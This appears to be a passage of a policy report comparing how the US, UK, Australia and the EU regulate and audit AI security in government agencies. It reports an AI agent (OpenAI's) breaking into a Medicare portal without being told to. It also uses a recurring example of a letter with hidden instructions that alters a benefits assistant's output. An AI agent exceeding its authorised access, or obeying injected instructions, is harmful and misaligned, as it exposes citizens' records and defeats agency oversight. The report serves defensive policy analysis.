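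Congress is also considering whether the government should test AI models before their release. The Congressional Research Service mentions a bill that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment, and a draft bill that covers security testing of the most advanced ones. Such tests could help agencies, which rarely have the staff or access to examine a model thoroughly. But the tests would not detect an AI assistant whose account can open too many files, because that fault is in the agency's own system.

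The objections are strongest against rules that prescribe a technique. A rule could instead set a limit and let each agency choose how to meet it. Software that processes material from outsiders could open only the records its current task requires, and the agency would have to test this before use. The benefits agency could comply with a credential limited to one case, while another agency might use a plan fixed in advance. Agencies would have to repeat the test each time a new model came out, but they wouldn't have to change their approach.

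CISA could probably issue such a rule without a new law, since FISMA allows directives against any "known or reasonably suspected" security threat, vulnerability or risk. Some assistants would become less useful, and agencies would need a way to approve exceptions, such as for a fraud investigator who has to compare many files. OMB and the inspectors general could add a question about the limit when they revise the FISMA metrics, so auditors would test it every year.

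## How other governments set and enforce AI security controls

To limit what an AI assistant can open, a government needs a specific control, a duty to follow it and someone outside the agency to test it. Other governments have put different parts of this arrangement in place. Australia publishes controls for AI applications, but mostly as advice. The United Kingdom sends outside reviewers to examine individual systems, but they check ordinary security. The European Union's AI law requires resistance to attack, a duty that falls mainly on the companies that supply AI systems.

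### The United Kingdom

The main British guidance on securing AI is the voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT argues that AI needs its own code because it differs from other software, and gives data poisoning and indirect prompt injection as examples. NIST, by contrast, expects the controls for AI to be largely existing ones.

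The code covers five phases of an AI system: secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life (Regulation Tomorrow, *Government publishes new AI cyber security code of practice and implementation guide*, 2025). Its measures include staff training on AI's weaknesses, recovery plans and monitoring of the system's behaviour (Business Wales, *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*). An agency could easily forget the end-of-life phase. If the benefits agency changed suppliers, it would have to dispose of the old search index, the stored prompts and any copy of the model that the supplier had adapted to the agency's letters.

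British officials intended the code to become an international standard, and DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* describes the plan to submit it to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). ETSI released the resulting standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026). It is now a European Norm, according to the AI Standards Hub, so national standards bodies across Europe adopt it as their own. DSIT plans to revise the British code to match.

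EN 304 223 remains voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Its main use for an agency is in purchasing. The benefits agency, for example, could cite the standard in its contract instead of drafting a long list of security terms. It would still need to set its own pass marks, because a baseline for every kind of AI can't specify how often hidden text can be allowed to falsify a medical summary.

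British departments do have binding rules for new digital services. The Secure by Design policy, introduced in 2024, requires central departments and their arm's-length bodies to build security into a project from the start and keep checking it, instead of seeking a single approval at the end. One of its ten general principles is to minimise the attack surface, meaning the routes an attacker could use. That would be a good reason to limit the benefits assistant's credentials to one case, but the principle doesn't mention AI credentials, and the project team largely assesses its own progress.

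GovAssure, which the Cabinet Office's Government Security Group launched in April 2023, adds an outside check. Each department identifies the systems its most important services depend on and assesses them against the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework, a list of security outcomes. An independent reviewer then examines the evidence for each system, whereas American inspectors general score an agency's whole programme.

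The first results were poor. According to figures that NIK, Poland's state audit office, quotes from the National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025), 35 departments assessed 72 critical systems themselves between April 2023 and July 2024, and independent reviewers assessed 58 of them. Departments had low levels of maturity in several basic controls, including asset management (knowing what equipment and software one has), monitoring and incident planning. The Government Security Group told ministers that the risk was extremely high.

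The same weaknesses would undermine controls on AI. A department with an incomplete inventory may not know which of its systems contain a chatbot, and one with poor monitoring would probably miss an assistant opening the wrong files. The National Audit Office's *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly* adds that the government did not know how vulnerable at least 228 outdated "legacy" systems were. One in three of the government's cyber security posts was vacant or filled by temporary staff in 2023–24.

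GovAssure's first year shows little about AI, since few departments ran AI agents then. The NCSC added material on AI-related risks to its framework in August 2025, so later reviews may cover more. However, each department chooses which systems to submit for review and what counts as part of each one. The benefits agency's database would be an obvious choice, but the reviewer would examine the letter-answering assistant only if the agency had counted it as part of the same system.

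### Australia's controls for AI

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual* (2026), known as the ISM, is a catalogue of controls much like NIST's. The Directorate describes it as its "considered advice". The Directorate publishes a new edition every three months and added AI material in each of the four editions from September 2025 to June 2026. In a similar period, NIST moved from a concept paper for its overlays to an annotated outline of one of them.

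The table applies four of the ISM's recommendations to the benefits assistant. The two on access and output come from the December 2025 changes (Australian Signals Directorate, 2025), and the one on accountability comes from the Australian Signals Directorate's *ISM March 2026 changes* (2026). IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence* describes the recommendation on training.

| Recommendation | At the benefits agency |
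|---|---|
| AI applications restrict access to sensitive data (ISM-2093). | The assistant's credential opens only the letter-writer's file. |
| AI applications filter content to detect and block sensitive data and improper output (ISM-2094). | Software compares the personal details in each draft with the letter-writer's file. |
| An organisation's consent comes before training models on its data (ISM-2103). | The supplier trains nothing on claimants' letters unless the agency agrees. |
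| The board or executive committee is accountable for ensuring that AI is secure, controllable and human-supervised (GOV-08). | The agency's top managers answer for the leaked address. |

The recommendation on output goes further than NIST's moderate baseline, which leaves out output filtering. The recommendation on access is weaker than it looks, because an agency could claim to restrict sensitive data by keeping its assistant out of the payroll system while still letting it open every claimant's file. The principle on accountability could help where different officials accept an AI's risks and authorise the system, as under OMB's rules. A board that answers for both decisions has a reason to ask whether anyone has considered hidden instructions, though it may know too little about the system to judge the answer.

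The June 2026 edition broadened its coverage of AI. According to IDM, it treats AI as something to protect, as something that helps write software and as a tool that organisations should use to defend themselves.

Australia also has outside assessors, who test systems against the ISM under the Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP). According to *ISM June 2026 changes*, by the security company Cybernion, they will now use the new controls to test AI features in systems that hold sensitive data. Cloud services must be assessed at least every 24 months. Frequent revision keeps the ISM current, but eight new editions can appear in that time, so the latest assessment an agency has for a service may predate several AI controls.

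### How Australia turns advice into duties

Australia's Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), run by the Department of Home Affairs, contains the binding requirements. Mallesons' *The Protective Security Policy Framework has been updated* explains that technical manuals, including those of the Australian Signals Directorate, are subordinate to these requirements and supply the detail. PSPF Release 2026 added training on the use of AI, according to the department's *PSPF Release 2026 now available* (2026).

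The PSPF binds "non-corporate Commonwealth entities", the departments and agencies that are legally part of the Australian government, including Services Australia. It does not bind the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which is a separate corporate body. OpenAI's agent tried the Institute before it turned to the Medicare portal, and other attackers looking for health data may also target both kinds of body.

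After taking technical advice, the head of the Department of Home Affairs can also issue directions that the head of each entity must follow. These directions resemble CISA's binding operational directives but cover more than computer flaws. The department's *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* lists one from February 2025 that requires entities to block DeepSeek's products, applications and web services and remove any they find. Like the American bans, this direction is harder to enforce against downloaded models.

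Supplier vetting is also becoming more centralised. According to iTnews' *Home Affairs streamlines risk vetting for gov tech suppliers*, one department can complete a risk assessment of a supplier and share it with the others. This avoids repeated work, much as FedRAMP does for cloud services, but a mistake in the shared assessment affects every department that relies on it.

The department's 2026 advisory on the most advanced AI models warns of a "vulnerability storm", in which AI makes known flaws and old systems more dangerous, and recommends applying basic security consistently. According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, the advisory refers agencies to the ISM and to the Essential Eight, the Australian Signals Directorate's list of basic measures such as patching, backups and multifactor login. The advisory adds that agencies do not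 need the most advanced models to stay protected.

### Changes after the Medicare breach

On 30 September 2026, days after the breach became public, the government ordered every department to speed up the replacement of old systems, starting with the more important ones. The first step, a stocktake of these systems, is due within six months (iTnews, *Home Affairs orders gov-wide 'legacy' system stocktake within six months*). The order appears to be PSPF Direction 002-2026, whose title refers to strengthening the government's defences "Against AI-Enabled Risks".

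The Queenslander's *AI breach prompts leaders to hit refresh on old tech* (2026) quotes Nigel Phair, a former head of the federal police's high-tech crime centre. Phair thinks government systems are probably older than people assume, but he warns against trying to lock everything up because no government has the time or money to secure all its data. Securing the most important systems first partly meets this objection. But that approach could leave systems like the Medicare portal exposed, since a website of published statistics would not have been an obvious first choice.

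The larger changes concern AI companies. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for an AI safety regulator, which the government announced on 10 November. The regulator could penalise companies that break mandatory safety and security rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. The country's AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of its review of the breach, including a suggestion to make it a crime for a company to develop a model that does harm if the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. This offence would cover cases like the Medicare breach, in which nobody had told the agent to break in.

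Compulsory reporting would not have shortened the longest delay in the Medicare case, which came before OpenAI had documented the breach. The plans also depend on skilled staff to test models and investigate incidents. The chief executive of the Australian Computer Society asked where those staff would come from, a fair question given Britain's difficulty in filling ordinary security posts.

The PM&C review recommends that agencies reduce the number of old and internet-facing systems they run and keep moving to secure, centralised data stores. It supports the basics in the earlier advisory but adds that agencies should make greater use of AI to defend themselves. Centralising data creates a risk for agencies that use an AI assistant, because if one store holds the records of several programmes, an assistant with excessive access can leak from all of them.

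### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes security a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. Article 15 requires them to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. The man's letter to the benefits office would count, since it is an attempt to alter the assistant's output. Where appropriate, the supplier must take measures against poisoned training data or components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

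Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems include those that public authorities use to evaluate whether someone is eligible for benefits. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, so an agency could argue that an assistant that drafts letters isn't high-risk. American agencies can make a similar argument about OMB's "high-impact" label.

National authorities enforce the EU's AI Act, except in the EU's own institutions, where the European Data Protection Supervisor enforces it. Inspections of high-risk systems have had little time to produce results, because the duties for those systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties, by at most 16 months for systems used to judge eligibility for benefits.

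A separate 2023 regulation covers the institutions' ordinary cybersecurity. Each institution must assess the maturity of its security at least every two years. It must also send an early warning to CERT-EU, the institutions' shared response team, within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. A joint board monitors compliance and can recommend an audit. As with FISMA in the United States, the requirements for an AI assistant depend largely on how each institution applies the general rules.

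### Whether independent review finds what self-reporting misses

GovAssure's design is almost ideal for testing whether independent reviewers find gaps that self-assessment misses, because departments assessed their systems before reviewers did. Suppose a benefits agency decided that its database met 30 of 40 outcomes, and a reviewer accepted only 22 of those. The reviewer would have found eight gaps that the agency missed. If the agency had reported all 18 failures itself, the reviewer would have reached the same result without finding anything new. The British government does not publish both scores for each system, so the low maturity that the National Audit Office reported could have arisen either way.

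The contrast between self-ratings and benchmark results seems starker in Australia. Its Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF) relies on a yearly self-assessment. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Progress ongoing to improve the Australian Government's cyber resilience* reports that in 2024–25, 92% of entities rated themselves effective overall and 79% rated their technology security effective. The Queenslander reports that 22% of government bodies met a benchmark on the Directorate's four-level scale of how sophisticated an attack they could handle. If both figures covered the same 100 entities, at least 57 would have rated their technology security effective while missing the benchmark.

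But the 22% also comes from what entities told the Directorate in a survey, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show that outsiders found something the entities had hidden. The figures differ because the first measures compliance with policy and the second measures technical strength. A good compliance score can therefore coexist with weak defences.

The directions provide a better clue. IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift* reports that all 100 entities declared full compliance with all five directions. Five directions date from that financial year, including one from July 2024 that told entities to identify and manage the risks of their vulnerable technology. The results came out in February 2026, according to GovTech Review's *Cybersecurity in federal agencies improving but more work needed* (2026). Seven months later the government ordered a new stocktake of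 old systems. Ministers would have had less need for it if the declarations had given them a reliable picture, although systems age and the new order may be broader.

Older evidence is more direct. In 2021, Australia's national auditor checked the reports of several entities and found that some had claimed to have basic security measures fully in place when they did not. In the United States, USDA's inspector general revealed the missing authorisations, which the department's own AI inventory had not shown.

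Independent review therefore probably finds gaps that self-reporting misses, though the evidence doesn't show how many, and of these cases, only USDA's is about AI. A central agency that relies on incident reports will also underestimate the number of attacks, even if each body fills in its yearly assessment honestly. Only 35% of Australian government bodies said they had reported at least half of their security incidents to the Directorate in the previous year, according to The Queenslander.

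### Why the results can't be ranked

| Government | Published result | Who judged | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, GovAssure | Significant gaps | Independent reviewers | 58 critical systems |
| Australia, PSPF | 92% effective overall | The entities themselves | Compliance with security policy, including staff and buildings |
| Australia, Signals Directorate | 22% met the benchmark | The entities themselves | Technical defences |
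| United States, USDA | 7 of 82 had an authorisation and complete records | The department's inspector general | AI uses |

These figures do not show that Australia's agencies are the safest. An agency can comply with a policy and still have weak technical defences, and an unauthorised AI use at USDA may be secure. Britain's reviewers looked only at systems that departments considered critical, which may be better or worse protected than the rest. None of the figures gives the share of AI assistants that resisted a test attack.

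Secrecy limits the comparison further. American inspectors general publish ratings for named agencies, whereas Britain and Australia mostly publish totals, because a list of the weakest departments would help attackers choose a target. That concern is reasonable, but publishing only totals means that claimants can't find out whether the office that holds their address passed its review. Britain could publish the share of systems for which reviewers lowered a department's own rating. That figure would measure how far self-reporting can be trusted, and it would not identify any system.
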